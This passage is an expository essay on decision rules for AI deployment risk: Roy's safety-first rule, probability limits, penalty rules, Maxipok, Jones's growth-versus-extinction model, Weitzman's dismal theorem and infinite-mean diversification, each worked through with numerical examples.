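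Under continuity, a person who prefers a good option to a mediocre one, and the mediocre one to a disaster, will still prefer the good option if it carries a small enough added chance of disaster. Most people behave this way when they drive across town to save money on a television, despite the small risk of a fatal crash. A developer with a 1 per cent limit may not. If a broad release has an expected net benefit of $900 million and an exceedance probability of exactly 1 per cent, and a narrow release has an expected net benefit of $100 million and no such risk, the developer chooses the broad release. But an added one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster would put the broad release over the limit, so the developer would have to switch to the narrow release and give up $800 million in expected net benefit.

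Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are made conditional on the same unrelated event. A probability limit can violate this. In the earlier example, a 1 per cent limit led the developer to choose the public API over open weights. Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a court will block the release entirely, leaving no harm and no benefit. Before the ruling, the exceedance probabilities and expected net benefits are half what they were. Publishing the weights has an exceedance probability of 1 per cent and an expected net benefit of $600 million, compared with 0.4 per cent and $450 million for the API. Both options satisfy the limit, so the developer plans to publish the weights. If the court then allows the release, the exceedance probability for open weights returns to 2 per cent, and the developer can no longer publish them under the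 same limit.

The developer could avoid the reversal by applying the limit only after the ruling. But every risk estimate averages over other uncertainties, such as whether thieves will attack or a rival will release a similar model. Someone has to decide which of these must be resolved before the limit applies, and a developer who wants to pass the test has an incentive to favor whichever choice lets it pass.

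### A penalty instead of a limit

Arzac uses a theorem of Markowitz's to show what the axioms do allow. If a person cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin, and accepts the axioms, the person must maximise expected wealth minus a fixed penalty times that probability. With λ for the penalty, the rule for deployment is

$$\max\; E(B-H)-\lambda\,P(H>h).$$

The corresponding utility function is a straight line with a sudden drop of λ at the threshold. With a threshold of $1 billion, the choice among the four invented policies compared under Telser's and Kataoka's rules depends on λ as follows.

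| Penalty for exceeding the threshold | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below $25 billion | Open weights |
| $25 billion to $100 billion | Public API |
| $100 billion to $310 billion | Gated access |
| Above $310 billion | Withhold |

The boundaries come from comparing neighbouring policies. Moving from the public API to open weights, for example, adds $300 million of expected net benefit and 1.2 percentage points of exceedance probability, so the two policies rank equally when the penalty is $300 million divided by 0.012, or $25 billion. This penalty is added to the harm itself, which expected net benefit already includes. A developer who adopts a 1 per cent limit and therefore chooses the public API is acting as if crossing the $1 billion line cost an extra $25 billion to $100 billion, a figure that others can dispute once it is stated.

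A fixed limit can also select a policy that no penalty would justify. Arzac gives an example with two risky assets and a survival level. The best portfolios have ruin probabilities of 35, 55 and 75 per cent and expected wealth of 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12, respectively. A 60 per cent limit on the probability of ruin selects the second. Tossing a coin to choose between the other two would give the same 55 per cent chance of ruin but a higher expected wealth, about 1.0.

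The same could happen with deployment. If the public API's expected net benefit were $400 million instead of $900 million, a developer applying a 1 per cent limit would still choose it. A lottery with a two-thirds chance of gated access and a one-third chance of open weights would have the same exceedance probability as the API, 0.8 per cent, but an expected net benefit of $600 million. Nobody would want a developer to decide by lottery, but the comparison shows that, for any given penalty, either gated access or open weights must be better than the API. Arzac advises finding the best option at every possible limit and discarding those that fail this test before choosing. When returns are jointly normal and the mean returns are above the survival level, no option fails the test. This isn't guaranteed for deployment policies whose tails have different shapes.

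Markowitz's theorem applies only to people who care about nothing except the mean and the probability of exceeding the threshold. Someone who also cares how far harm exceeds the threshold needs a different utility function. The theorem also requires finite means, which some heavy-tailed harm distributions lack.

Actual choices seem to mix the two criteria. In experiments, Levy and Levy (2009), in *The safety first expected utility model*, found that safety first led people to make choices that neither risk aversion nor prospect theory, a leading psychological account of choice under risk, can explain. Safety first alone did not explain their choices either. Levy and Levy propose a weighted average of Roy's criterion and ordinary expected utility, which takes the same form as Markowitz's penalty if the ordinary utility function is linear. Their results describe how people choose but don't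 establish whether a company should choose that way on behalf of others.

### Roy's practical reply

Roy had some reason to doubt that anyone would welcome the advice to maximise expected utility. The advice is hard to follow because it requires people to assign a utility to every possible outcome, which few could do.

Roumasset (2023) makes a similar complaint in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*. Drawing on the economist Richard Day, Roumasset argues that expected utility theory suffers from "procedural irrationality" and that applying it to a poor farmer's choice of technique requires highly restrictive assumptions. Roumasset proposes lexicographic safety first instead. A lexicographic rule ranks options by one criterion at a time, using later criteria only to break ties left by earlier ones.

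Maximising expected utility is even harder for a developer than for the farmer, who at least knows the household that would go hungry. The developer must put a value on every level of harm to strangers, from a few thousand dollars to the deaths of millions. A harm threshold and a probability limit are only two numbers, and an outsider can check whether the developer has kept to them. But Markowitz's penalty also needs only two numbers, *h* and λ. Roy's reply therefore supports keeping the rule simple but gives little reason to refuse all trade-offs, since the penalty rule allows them and is about as simple.

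### Harm beyond the threshold

Critics of Roy's rule most often complain that it ignores how bad a disaster is. Take two new policies, E and F, whose harm follows a power law above the $1 billion threshold. For a tail index α above 1, the expected harm beyond the threshold is

$$E[\max(H-h,0)]=\frac{h\,P(H>h)}{\alpha-1}.$$

| | Policy E | Policy F |
|---|---|---|
| Tail index | 1.1 | 3 |
| Probability of harm above $1 billion | 0.05% | 0.1% |
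| Probability of harm above $10 billion | 0.004% | 0.0001% |
| Average harm when it exceeds $1 billion | $11 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Expected harm beyond $1 billion | $5 million | $0.5 million |

Roy's rule selects Policy E because it is half as likely to exceed the harm threshold. But Policy E has ten times the expected harm beyond the threshold and is about 40 times as likely to cause more than $10 billion in damage.

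Nawrocki and Viole (2014), in *Behavioral finance in financial market theory, utility theory, portfolio theory*, make the same complaint about value at risk, which does not show that the actual loss might be several times the stated amount. They order risk measures by the power to which each raises the shortfall below a target. A power of 0 gives the probability of missing the target, as in Roy's rule. A power of 1 gives the average shortfall, which weights every extra dollar of loss equally. A power of 2 gives semivariance, which penalises large shortfalls more than proportionately. They report that Markowitz rejected value at risk and accepted only variance and semivariance as properly grounded in expected utility.

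This advice is hard to follow when harms have heavy tails. Policy E, with a tail index of 1.1, has a finite average excess but an infinite semivariance. Judged by semivariance, which Markowitz preferred, Policy E is infinitely bad, and so is every other policy with a tail index of 2 or less, however small its probability of exceeding the threshold.

Even the average excess is sensitive to the index when the index is near 1. If Policy E's index were 1.05 instead of 1.1, its expected harm beyond the threshold would double to $10 million, and at 1.01 it would be $50 million. In both cases, the probability of exceeding $1 billion would still be 0.05 per cent. A defender of Roy's rule can fairly say that this probability depends less on the part of the tail the developer knows least about. That makes it easier to estimate, but it doesn't make Policy E safer for the people who would suffer the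 $11 billion losses.

The step utility would be right if everything past the threshold were equally bad. This is nearly true for the shareholders of a company that goes bankrupt at $1 billion, because they can lose no more, but the company's victims can. If a developer sets *h* at the point of its own insolvency, the rule therefore suits its shareholders but leaves out most of the damage in the worst cases. A regulator could add a second limit at, say, $10 billion, which would count against Policy E, or use expected shortfall instead.

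### Benefits forgone and the risks of withholding

Because Roy's rule ignores benefits, it led to withholding the model in the earlier example, even though gated access had an expected net benefit $310 million higher. If withholding carried no risk, following the rule would mean never giving users access to any model.

Withholding has risks too, though. Suppose attackers will use a rival's model to find software flaws, and vetted defenders could use the withheld one to patch them. If the chance of more than $1 billion of damage is 0.3 per cent under withholding and 0.2 per cent under gated access, Roy's rule favours gated access because it lowers the chance of damage that large, even with revenue ignored. The result depends on which damage *H* includes. A developer who counts only damage done with its own model will nearly always find withholding safest. Counting all damage requires an estimate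 of what attackers and defenders would do without the model, which is much harder and leaves more room for wishful thinking.

The penalty rule permits cautious deployment more readily. Arzac shows that an investor who uses it, and whose wealth is above the survival level, never accepts a fair bet that carries a chance of ruin but always accepts a favourable bet if the stake can be small enough. The proof covers distributions with infinite variance, provided the mean is finite.

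A power law for harm, with tail index α, illustrates the reason. If a developer reduces a deployment to a fraction *q* of its full size, and benefits and harms shrink in proportion, harm exceeds *h* only when the full-size harm would have exceeded *h*/*q*. The exceedance probability therefore falls roughly as *q* to the power of α, while the benefit falls as *q*. With an index of 1.5, a pilot at one-hundredth of full size has one-hundredth of the benefit and about one-thousandth of the exceedance probability, so if the pilot is small enough, its benefit outweighs the penalty. With an index of 0.5, the probability falls only to about a tenth, so shrinking the deployment worsens the trade-off between benefit and exceedance probability.

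Harm may not shrink with the number of users. One malicious customer among a hundred may do as much damage as one among a million, and a developer cannot publish a model's weights on a small scale. The argument supports pilots only where limiting use also limits damage.

### Where to put the threshold

The choice between Policies E and F also depends on where the threshold is set. Policy E is less likely to exceed $1 billion, but the two exceedance curves cross at about $1.44 billion, and Policy F is less likely to exceed any threshold above that. Raising the threshold from $1 billion to $1.5 billion therefore reverses the choice.

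Insurers have long faced this problem. *Utility Concept Applied to the Theory of Insurance* notes that actuarial studies usually did not recommend a particular degree of stability to a company, apparently because actuaries considered the question outside their field. They supplied facts and figures, and their superiors decided. An AI developer could divide the work in the same way, with evaluators estimating the curve and accountable managers or officials choosing the line. If a legislature writes a threshold into law, that settles who chooses the number, but the number may still be wrong.

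Choosing a threshold is often easier than it looks. The decision-maker doesn't need one when one policy stochastically dominates the other. For Policies E and F, they only have to decide whether disaster begins above or below $1.44 billion, which is much easier than deciding exactly where it begins. Publishing the whole exceedance curve would also make it harder for a developer to pick a threshold that favors its preferred policy.

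Some thresholds mark a real change in circumstances, such as the point where an insurer fails, hospitals run out of beds or a population dies out. A round figure such as $1 billion is more arbitrary, and a small difference in harm that crosses it should rarely decide a policy. Expected value also requires judgements of this kind, since someone has to decide how many dollars a death is worth.

### Many deployments

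A limit that looks strict for one decision can permit a large total risk. If a developer makes 100 independent deployments, each with an exceedance probability of 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one of them exceeds the threshold is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{100}\approx 9.5\%.$$

If each of 1,000 independent deployments has a 0.1 per cent chance of exceeding the harm threshold, the chance that at least one will exceed it is 63 per cent. To keep the total chance for 100 deployments at 0.1 per cent, each would need a limit of about 1 in 100,000. A limit per decision also rewards a developer for splitting one risky release into several that each pass.

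The obvious reply is to set the limit for a whole programme or year and divide it among the deployments, which requires some knowledge of how their failures are related. If 100 deployments each have a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as low as 0.1 per cent if a flaw in a shared model would make them all fail together, but would be 10 per cent if no two could fail together. A shared flaw could also cause far more damage at once, so the lower probability does not necessarily make the programme safer. Roy's rule also does not specify how a developer should divide the limit among products, or how a regulator should divide it among companies.

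Samuelson's essay concerns the opposite mistake, the belief that repetition makes a bad risk acceptable. Samuelson offered some lunch colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused but offered to take 100 such bets, because the law of averages would make a profit almost certain. The colleague was right that a profit was almost certain, since it takes only 34 wins in 100 tosses and the chance of at least that many is over 99 per cent. But the possible loss had grown to $10,000. Samuelson proved that someone who maximises expected utility, and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series might reach, must also refuse the series. Such a person would refuse the last toss whatever had happened before, then the one before it, and so on back to the first.

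The colleague had looked only at the probability of a gain. Samuelson points out that an insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers doubles the range of its possible losses. It lowers the risk to each owner only by spreading the same ships over more owners. Similarly, a developer who launches 100 products adds risks together, and a high chance of an overall profit does not make the worst case less severe.

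The penalty rule handles repetition more consistently than a limit per decision. With λ at $50 billion, a 0.1 per cent exceedance probability carries a penalty of $50 million. If each breach is a separate loss, the penalty for 100 such deployments is $5 billion, so the developer gets the same answer by judging them one at a time or all together. But if each deployment brings an expected net benefit of $60 million, a developer following the rule would approve all 100, despite a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one disaster. Someone who finds that chance intolerable despite the expected benefit must believe that the penalty per breach should be higher or that the rule leaves something out.

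### Maxipok

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed, as a rule of thumb, that anyone pursuing the impartial good should "maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that either wipes out the intelligent life that began on Earth or does drastic and lasting damage to what that life could become. The principle, called Maxipok, is Roy's rule with existential catastrophe as the disaster level.

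William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), object that Maxipok ignores differences among the futures in which humanity survives. In their main example, advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk but lock in a more authoritarian society, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If a future without either problem is worth 1, refusing the world government has an expected value of 0.99 and forming it has a value of 0.95, but following Maxipok would mean forming it because that eliminates the risk.

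MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of any action *x* into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with the subscript *b* for a baseline in which the decision-maker does nothing useful. Then

$$\Delta EV_x=(P_x-P_b)K_b+P_x(K_x-K_b).$$

The first term, the only one that counts under maxipok, measures the gain from a lower risk of catastrophe. The second measures the change in the value of surviving. For the world government, the terms are +0.01 and −0.05.

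Ignoring the second term would do little harm if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and no action could change that. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and examine three arguments for it. If it held, the step utility would be nearly accurate, because all the futures on the safe side of the line would be worth about the same.

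One argument is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually converge on a near-best form. MacAskill and Assadi answer that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or avoid finding out. Another argument is that value has an upper limit which most surviving civilisations would approach. They reply that even if goodness has a limit, badness does not seem to have one, since a future of mass suffering gets worse as more beings suffer. This is the same objection as the one about Policies E and F, that a threshold rule treats all outcomes beyond the threshold alike even though some are much worse than others.

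The remaining argument is that the best uses of resources are so much better than the rest that only futures devoted to them matter. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided on this, but think it would not establish Dichotomy even if it were true. Different groups may control different shares of the universe's resources, and if some use theirs well and others badly, the total value could fall anywhere between the extremes.

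Another argument for Maxipok is that the effects of everything except existential catastrophe fade with time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become permanent this century, particularly around the development of artificial general intelligence. On this view, a developer comparing deployment policies should consider who would end up controlling the system as well as whether it might cause a catastrophe.

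Maxipok's defenders can reasonably reply that any rule of thumb will fail in some cases, so the fair test is whether it gives better advice than other simple rules, and the world-government example does not supply a better one. They can also accept a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most of the ways to lock in a worse future would destroy more than 90 per cent of its value and so count as existential catastrophes. A permanent loss of only 5 per cent would then be unusual. But this is a forecast about the distant future, and neither side has much evidence for its view. Maxipok also has a practical advantage, because governments that disagree about what the future should look like may still agree to avoid extinction.

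### Jones's model of growth and extinction risk

The economist Charles Jones has treated the use of advanced AI as a problem in expected utility, with extinction as one of the possible outcomes. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary of Jones's work for non-economists that also extends it, sets out the simplest version. Society can switch on an AI system for *T* years. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate *g*, and humanity faces an annual extinction risk δ. For simplicity, people face all the risk at the start and then, if they survive, enjoy the higher consumption. Starting from consumption of *c*₀, the planner solves

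$$\max_T\; e^{-\delta T}\,u\!\left(c_0e^{gT}\right).$$

Running the AI slightly longer raises consumption *c* at the rate *g*, which adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) to utility, where *u*′ is the value of a little extra consumption. It also puts the whole of current utility at risk, at an expected cost of δ × *u*(*c*). The planner should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

$$\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)}=\frac{g}{\delta}.$$

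The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Estimates from surveys in the United States are about 6. If AI brought 30 per cent growth and a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, the planner would keep it running until a year of life was worth 30 times annual consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which Jones describes with a parameter γ. When γ is 1, doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, and when γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent annual risk, the model and two threshold rules give the following results.

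| Rule | Years the AI runs | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Roy's rule | 0 | 0% |
| Chance constraint with a 1% limit | 1.0 | 1% |
| Expected utility, γ = 3 | 2.4 | 2.4% |
| Expected utility, γ = 2 | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| Expected utility, γ = 1 | 40 | 33% |

A planner with a γ of 2 or 3 behaves much like someone who has set a low limit on the probability of extinction, while a planner with a γ of 1 accepts a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. The choice of γ therefore matters about as much as the choice of *p* in a chance constraint, and its implications are harder for an outsider to see. Unlike a fixed limit, the risk allowed by the model rises with the size of the benefit. If growth is 10 per cent, the planner keeps the AI switched off when the annual risk is above about 1.7 per cent, because the ratio of growth to risk is then below 6. If growth is 30 per cent, the cutoff is 5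 per cent.

The differences are greatest if AI brings an economic singularity, meaning infinite growth in a finite time. When γ is 1, utility has no upper bound, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. When γ is 2, utility can never exceed 7 on a scale where life today is worth 6. If the alternative is to stay at today's level of consumption, the planner should accept a risk of at most one in seven, however rich the survivors would become. When γ is 3, the upper bound is 6.5 and the highest acceptable risk is about 8 per cent. Bounded utility therefore keeps the planner from accepting almost any risk of extinction for an enormous reward. Roy's rule also prevents this, because it ignores rewards altogether.

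Benefits measured in lives count for more than benefits measured in consumption. If AI also makes the population grow by 0.5 per cent a year, the model subtracts this from the 1 per cent extinction risk, leaving 0.5 per cent. With a γ of 2, the AI then runs for about 11 years instead of 4.5. The subtraction assumes that creating new people can make up for a chance of losing all the existing ones, which many people would reject.

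*‘The AI Dilemma’* also considers a six-month pause that makes the system safer, lowering the annual risk from 1 per cent to either 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. If growth is 30 per cent with AI and 2 per cent without it, the pause usually reduces welfare slightly because it delays the benefits. It helps only when extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the planner discounts the future lightly or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. The gain can then reach 3.27 per cent of the value of the future, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4 per cent. Someone who cared only about the probability of extinction would approve any pause that lowered it, however much the delay reduced welfare.

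Jones's planner knows the growth rate and the annual risk, and can suffer nothing worse than extinction, so Jones does not have to estimate how bad a disaster might be. Most harms from a deployed system would fall short of extinction and vary enormously in size. To compare policies by expected value, a developer needs the average harm under each one, but some heavy-tailed distributions have no finite average.

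## Calculations where expected harm is infinite or set by its cap

If harm follows a power law with a tail index of 1 or less, its mean is infinite. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a harm then has infinite expected harm, and so does a policy that is certain to cause it. Anyone would prefer the first policy, but expected value cannot rank the two. The probability of exceeding any high threshold can rank them, because it is a million times lower under the first policy.

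The best argument for Roy's rule is that the probability of exceeding a threshold exists for every distribution. Value at risk also exists for every distribution, and Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) point out in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that it is always finite. When expected harm is infinite, expected shortfall is also infinite, so it cannot rank policies. Telser's rule and Markowitz's penalty cannot rank them either, because both include expected harm.

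The argument also supports rules other than Roy's. Roy's rule gives a finite answer because its step utility is bounded above and below, and expected utility is finite for any utility function bounded in this way. For example, a developer could count every death equally up to the world's population and always get a finite answer.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) asked how much people should give up now to protect a future that climate change might ruin. He also reached an infinite expectation, but in a different way. Consumption cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, so the expected loss of consumption is finite. The infinite expectation comes from the value of extra consumption to people who have almost none left.

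Set today's consumption at 1 and let *C* be consumption about two centuries from now. Weitzman assumes that an extra unit of consumption is then worth *C* to the power of minus γ, where γ has the same meaning as in Jones's model. When γ is 2, people with a tenth of today's consumption value an extra dollar 100 times as much as people today. Apart from discounting, the amount worth giving up now to secure one more unit later is the expected value of this quantity. If *Y* = ln *C* is normal with a known mean μ and standard deviation *s*,

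$$E[C^{-\gamma}]=E[e^{-\gamma Y}]=e^{-\gamma\mu+\gamma^2s^2/2},$$

which is finite however large *s* is.

But nobody knows *s*, which in the climate case is how strongly the temperature responds to greenhouse gases, and for an AI system might be how much the model multiplies the damage an attacker can do. Weitzman supposes that people start with a vague prior that weights each value of *s* by *s* to the power of minus *j*, and then learn from *n* observations. To predict *Y*, they average the normal curves for all the values of *s* that the data leave possible. A few of those curves are very wide, and they account for nearly all the probability far from the centre. The average is a Student-t distribution, whose density far from the centre falls only as a power of the distance, with exponent *n* + *j*. More data make this tail steeper but never make it normal.

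Now let *z* = −*Y* be the fall in the logarithm of consumption. In the far tail, falls of size *z* contribute roughly

$$e^{\gamma z}\times z^{-(n+j)}$$

to the expectation. Exponential growth eventually beats any power, so the total is infinite for every finite *n*. With γ = 2 and *n* + *j* = 10, the product is 0.002 at *z* = 5, 0.05 at *z* = 10 and about 23,000 at *z* = 20.

The last of these falls would leave people with two-billionths of today's consumption, but they would starve long before that. Weitzman therefore sets a floor on consumption at the level where people die. The floor depends on *V*, the value society puts on avoiding its own destruction, measured per person in multiples of current consumption. For γ = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + *V*). The expectation is then finite, but by the theorem it grows without limit as *V* grows, however much data people have.

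Economists infer the value of a statistical life from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, and ordinary estimates suggest a *V* of about 100. For the end of civilisation, a *V* of 1,000 or far more might be appropriate. Weitzman calculates that a *V* of 1,000 justifies giving up 83 per cent of consumption to remove a 0.5 per cent chance of such an end. The same formula gives 33 per cent when *V* is 100.

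Roy's rule needs no value for *V*, but the first half of the argument still applies to it. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a result at least five standard deviations above the mean is 1 in 3.5 million. Under a Student-t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which applies when the scale is estimated from ten observations, the chance of a result at least five scale units above the centre is about 1 in 2,700. A developer who treats an estimated scale as known can therefore understate the exceedance probability by a factor of more than 1,000.

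### The replies of Nordhaus and Pindyck

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of distribution matters but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, developed the objections, one of which concerns utility. If extra consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a fatal impact is one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies, however, accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much.

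A fat tail alone is also not enough to make the expected value infinite. Suppose that the density of consumption near zero is proportional to *c* to the power of *b*. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite whenever risk aversion γ is less than *b* + 1, so an infinite value requires a very fat tail, very strong risk aversion or some of both. Weitzman applies a Student-t distribution to the logarithm of consumption, which makes the tail of consumption heavier than any power law. Nordhaus sees little reason to insist on that form. He finds that the distribution of collapses in national output since 1950 has a tail thin enough to keep the expected value finite at ordinary levels of risk aversion.

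Knowledge from outside the sample can also make expected harm finite. Nordhaus uses ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12°C. A new AI model has no comparable record, so an upper limit on its harm has to be based on something else, such as the number of people it could reach.

Finally, Weitzman's theorem does not compare policies. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would add the same expected harm under every policy and would not affect the choice. Similarly, a developer can ignore a catastrophe when choosing a deployment policy if it is right that the catastrophe would happen under any policy it adopted.

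Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that the infinity is a warning. Anyone can remove it by cutting off the tail or limiting the utility function, but the answer then depends heavily on how they do so. He still wanted economists to do cost-benefit analyses under many different assumptions about extreme outcomes, and to respect any conclusion that held under all of them.

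*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) shows that this dependence can be in an unexpected direction. Pindyck compares a thin-tailed exponential distribution of warming with a fat-tailed Pareto distribution. Both give about a 10 per cent chance of more than 4.5°C. Consumption is 1/(1 + *T*) at a warming of *T* degrees, and γ is 2. He then assumes that the value of extra consumption stops rising above some temperature. His formulas give the following expected values of extra consumption, scaled so that the value without warming is 1.

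| Temperature at which the value stops rising | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No limit | 13 | Infinite |

With a limit at 5°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending on prevention, because it gives moderate warming a higher probability. Roy's rule would be just as sensitive to the choice of threshold. The chance of more than 3°C is higher under the exponential distribution (22 per cent, against 16 per cent under the Pareto), but the chance of more than 10°C is higher under the Pareto (4.1 per cent, against 0.7 per cent).

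Pindyck adds that climate is only one of several possible catastrophes. If society faced 12 of them and would pay 10 per cent of its income to avert any one alone, it could not pay 120 per cent to avert them all. Weitzman's list of other candidates includes "runaway computer systems", though he thought climate change was the most serious.

The critics are right that an infinite willingness to pay can't guide policy, but a finite figure can still depend mostly on a limit that somebody chose with little evidence, as Weitzman argues. Such dependence on a chosen limit also arises in a much simpler calculation without risk aversion or learning.

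### Deaths with an upper limit

No deployment can kill more people than are alive, which is about 8 billion. Suppose the number of deaths *X* follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum *m* of 1,000 and a tail index of 0.5, and that any value above a cap *M* counts as *M* deaths. The mean is

$$E[\min(X,M)]=m+\int_m^M\left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{1/2}dx=2\sqrt{mM}-m.$$

With a cap of 8 billion deaths, the mean is about 5.7 million. If a safeguard limited the worst case to 800 million, the mean would be about 1.8 million. In both cases, the probability of more than 10,000 deaths is the square root of 1,000/10,000, or 32 per cent.

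About half of the 5.7 million comes from one outcome, the 1-in-2,800 chance that everyone dies. The mean also depends on how the analyst applies the cap. Counting outcomes above 8 billion as 8 billion gives 5.7 million, while deleting them and rescaling the remaining probabilities gives 2.8 million. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, warn that when a distribution is cut off in this way, the results often vary greatly with the method.

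The tail index matters even more than the cap.

| Tail index | Mean deaths, cap of 8 billion | Mean deaths, cap of 800 million | Probability of more than 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 million | 1.8 million | 32% |
| 0.7 | 390,000 | 194,000 | 20% |
| 1 | 16,900 | 14,600 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3% |

With the higher cap, lowering the index from 1.5 to 0.5 multiplies the mean by about 1,900 but the probability by only 10. Researchers have fitted indices both above and below 1 to records of large losses, so a developer could not easily rule out either end of this range.

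The mean is still useful, even though it rests on the part of the distribution that the developer knows least about. A 1-in-2,800 chance of killing everyone is a good reason to reject a deployment, and the mean gives that chance great weight. The mean is sensitive to the cap because the cap greatly changes how many people might die, whereas Roy's rule with a threshold of 10,000 deaths would treat the two caps alike.

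The exceedance probability is stable partly because the threshold is low. At a threshold of 1 billion deaths and a tail index of 0.5, the probability is 0.1 per cent with the higher cap and zero with the lower one. With the higher cap and an index of 1.5, it is one in a billion. A developer who sets the threshold at a catastrophic level therefore needs much the same knowledge of the tail as one who calculates the mean.

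A comparison of two means can be more reliable than either mean. If a safeguard lowers the minimum from 1,000 deaths to 250 and leaves the index and cap unchanged, it halves both expected deaths, under either cap, and the probability of more than 10,000 deaths. The developer can recommend the safeguard without knowing which cap is right. But the cap matters when weighing the deployment against its benefits. If the system would save 3 million lives on average, its net benefit is positive with a cap of 800 million and negative with a cap of 8 billion. The cap also matters when choosing between a public API and open weights if a working shut-off mechanism lowers it for one of them.

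### Splitting a deployment in two

A developer might try to reduce the risk by spreading it, for instance by serving half the users with one system and half with another, built separately. Suppose the harms are independent and each is half of what the same system would cause if it served everyone. Very large totals nearly always come from one extreme harm, and that harm now has to be twice as large at full scale to cross the threshold. For a power law with tail index α and a high threshold, therefore,

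$$P\!\left(\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}>h\right)\approx 2P(X>2h)\approx 2^{1-\alpha}P(X>h).$$

The first factor, 2, reflects the two chances of something going wrong, and the second, 2 to the power of minus α, reflects the smaller size of each harm. When α is 3, splitting cuts the exceedance probability to a quarter. When α is 1, the two effects cancel, and when α is 0.5, splitting multiplies the probability by about 1.4. With ten systems instead of two, splitting multiplies the probability by one-hundredth when α is 3 and by about 3.2 when α is 0.5.

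Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved a stronger result than this approximation in 2022. If independent Pareto losses have the same index of 1 or less, any weighted average of two or more of them is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given threshold above the minimum loss.

A short proof covers two equal shares with an index of 1 and a minimum of 1. The average exceeds *x* whenever either loss exceeds 2*x* − 1, because the other is at least 1. The probability that at least one does so is

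$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{2x-1}\right)^2=\frac{4x-3}{(2x-1)^2},$$

which is greater than 1/*x*, the probability for a single loss, whenever *x* is above 1. The result carries over to smaller indices because raising a Pareto loss with index 1 to the power of 1/α gives a loss with index α. Averaging after taking the power gives at least as much as averaging before, so the split can only look worse.

Chen and colleagues prove that this never happens when the mean is finite, unless the losses are always identical. *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, a review of this research, notes that diversifying across independent losses with a common distribution and a finite mean makes the portfolio's loss less spread out. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, extend the infinite-mean result to portfolios that are already partly diversified.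 They show that dividing a fixed total exposure more evenly raises the exceedance probability at every threshold. The advice reverses for gains. If the benefits of separate research projects follow this kind of infinite-mean distribution, spreading money across them makes the total more likely to pass any given target. A developer who divides a release can therefore raise both the chance of reaching a given level of benefit and the risk of exceeding a given level of harm.

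The result is weaker when deaths are capped. *Further Developments on Stochastic Dominance for Convex Combinations of Infinite-Mean Random Variables* (2025) shows that, if the cap is high enough, the more diversified portfolio still has the higher exceedance probability over a large range of thresholds. In the example with a minimum of 1,000 deaths, an index of 0.5 and a cap of 8 billion, each half-size system can kill at most 4 billion people.

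| | One system | Two independent half-size systems |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 5.7 million | 5.7 million |
| Probability of more than 10,000 deaths | 32% | 44% |
| Probability of more than 1 million deaths | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Probability of more than 5 billion deaths | 1 in 2,200 | Below 1 in 2 million |

Roy's rule favours the single system at a threshold of 10,000 or 1 million deaths and the split at 5 billion. Expected deaths are the same for both, so expected value favours neither. Someone who thinks human extinction would be much more than twice as bad as the death of half the population would choose the split, even though it makes smaller disasters more likely.

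The comparison depends on the systems failing independently. If both run on the same model and one flaw causes proportionate harm in each, the total harm is the same as for a single system, so splitting makes no difference at any threshold. Chen and colleagues show that the penalty for splitting remains even when each loss occurs only after a triggering event, provided that the comparison holds the average chance of a trigger constant.

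Pooling losses among companies has the same drawback. In Chen and colleagues' market model, firms with infinite-mean losses do not share them with each other, though they may pay a more risk-tolerant outside party to take on the losses. A mutual insurance fund for AI developers would therefore do little for such losses. However, a real developer's own losses would have a finite mean because bankruptcy would limit them.

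### Releasing in stages

A staged release also divides exposure, but over time. Suppose a developer releases a system to 10 per cent of users and later to the other 90 per cent, with independent harms in each stage. Far in the tail, the exceedance probability is about

$$0.1^{\alpha}+0.9^{\alpha}$$

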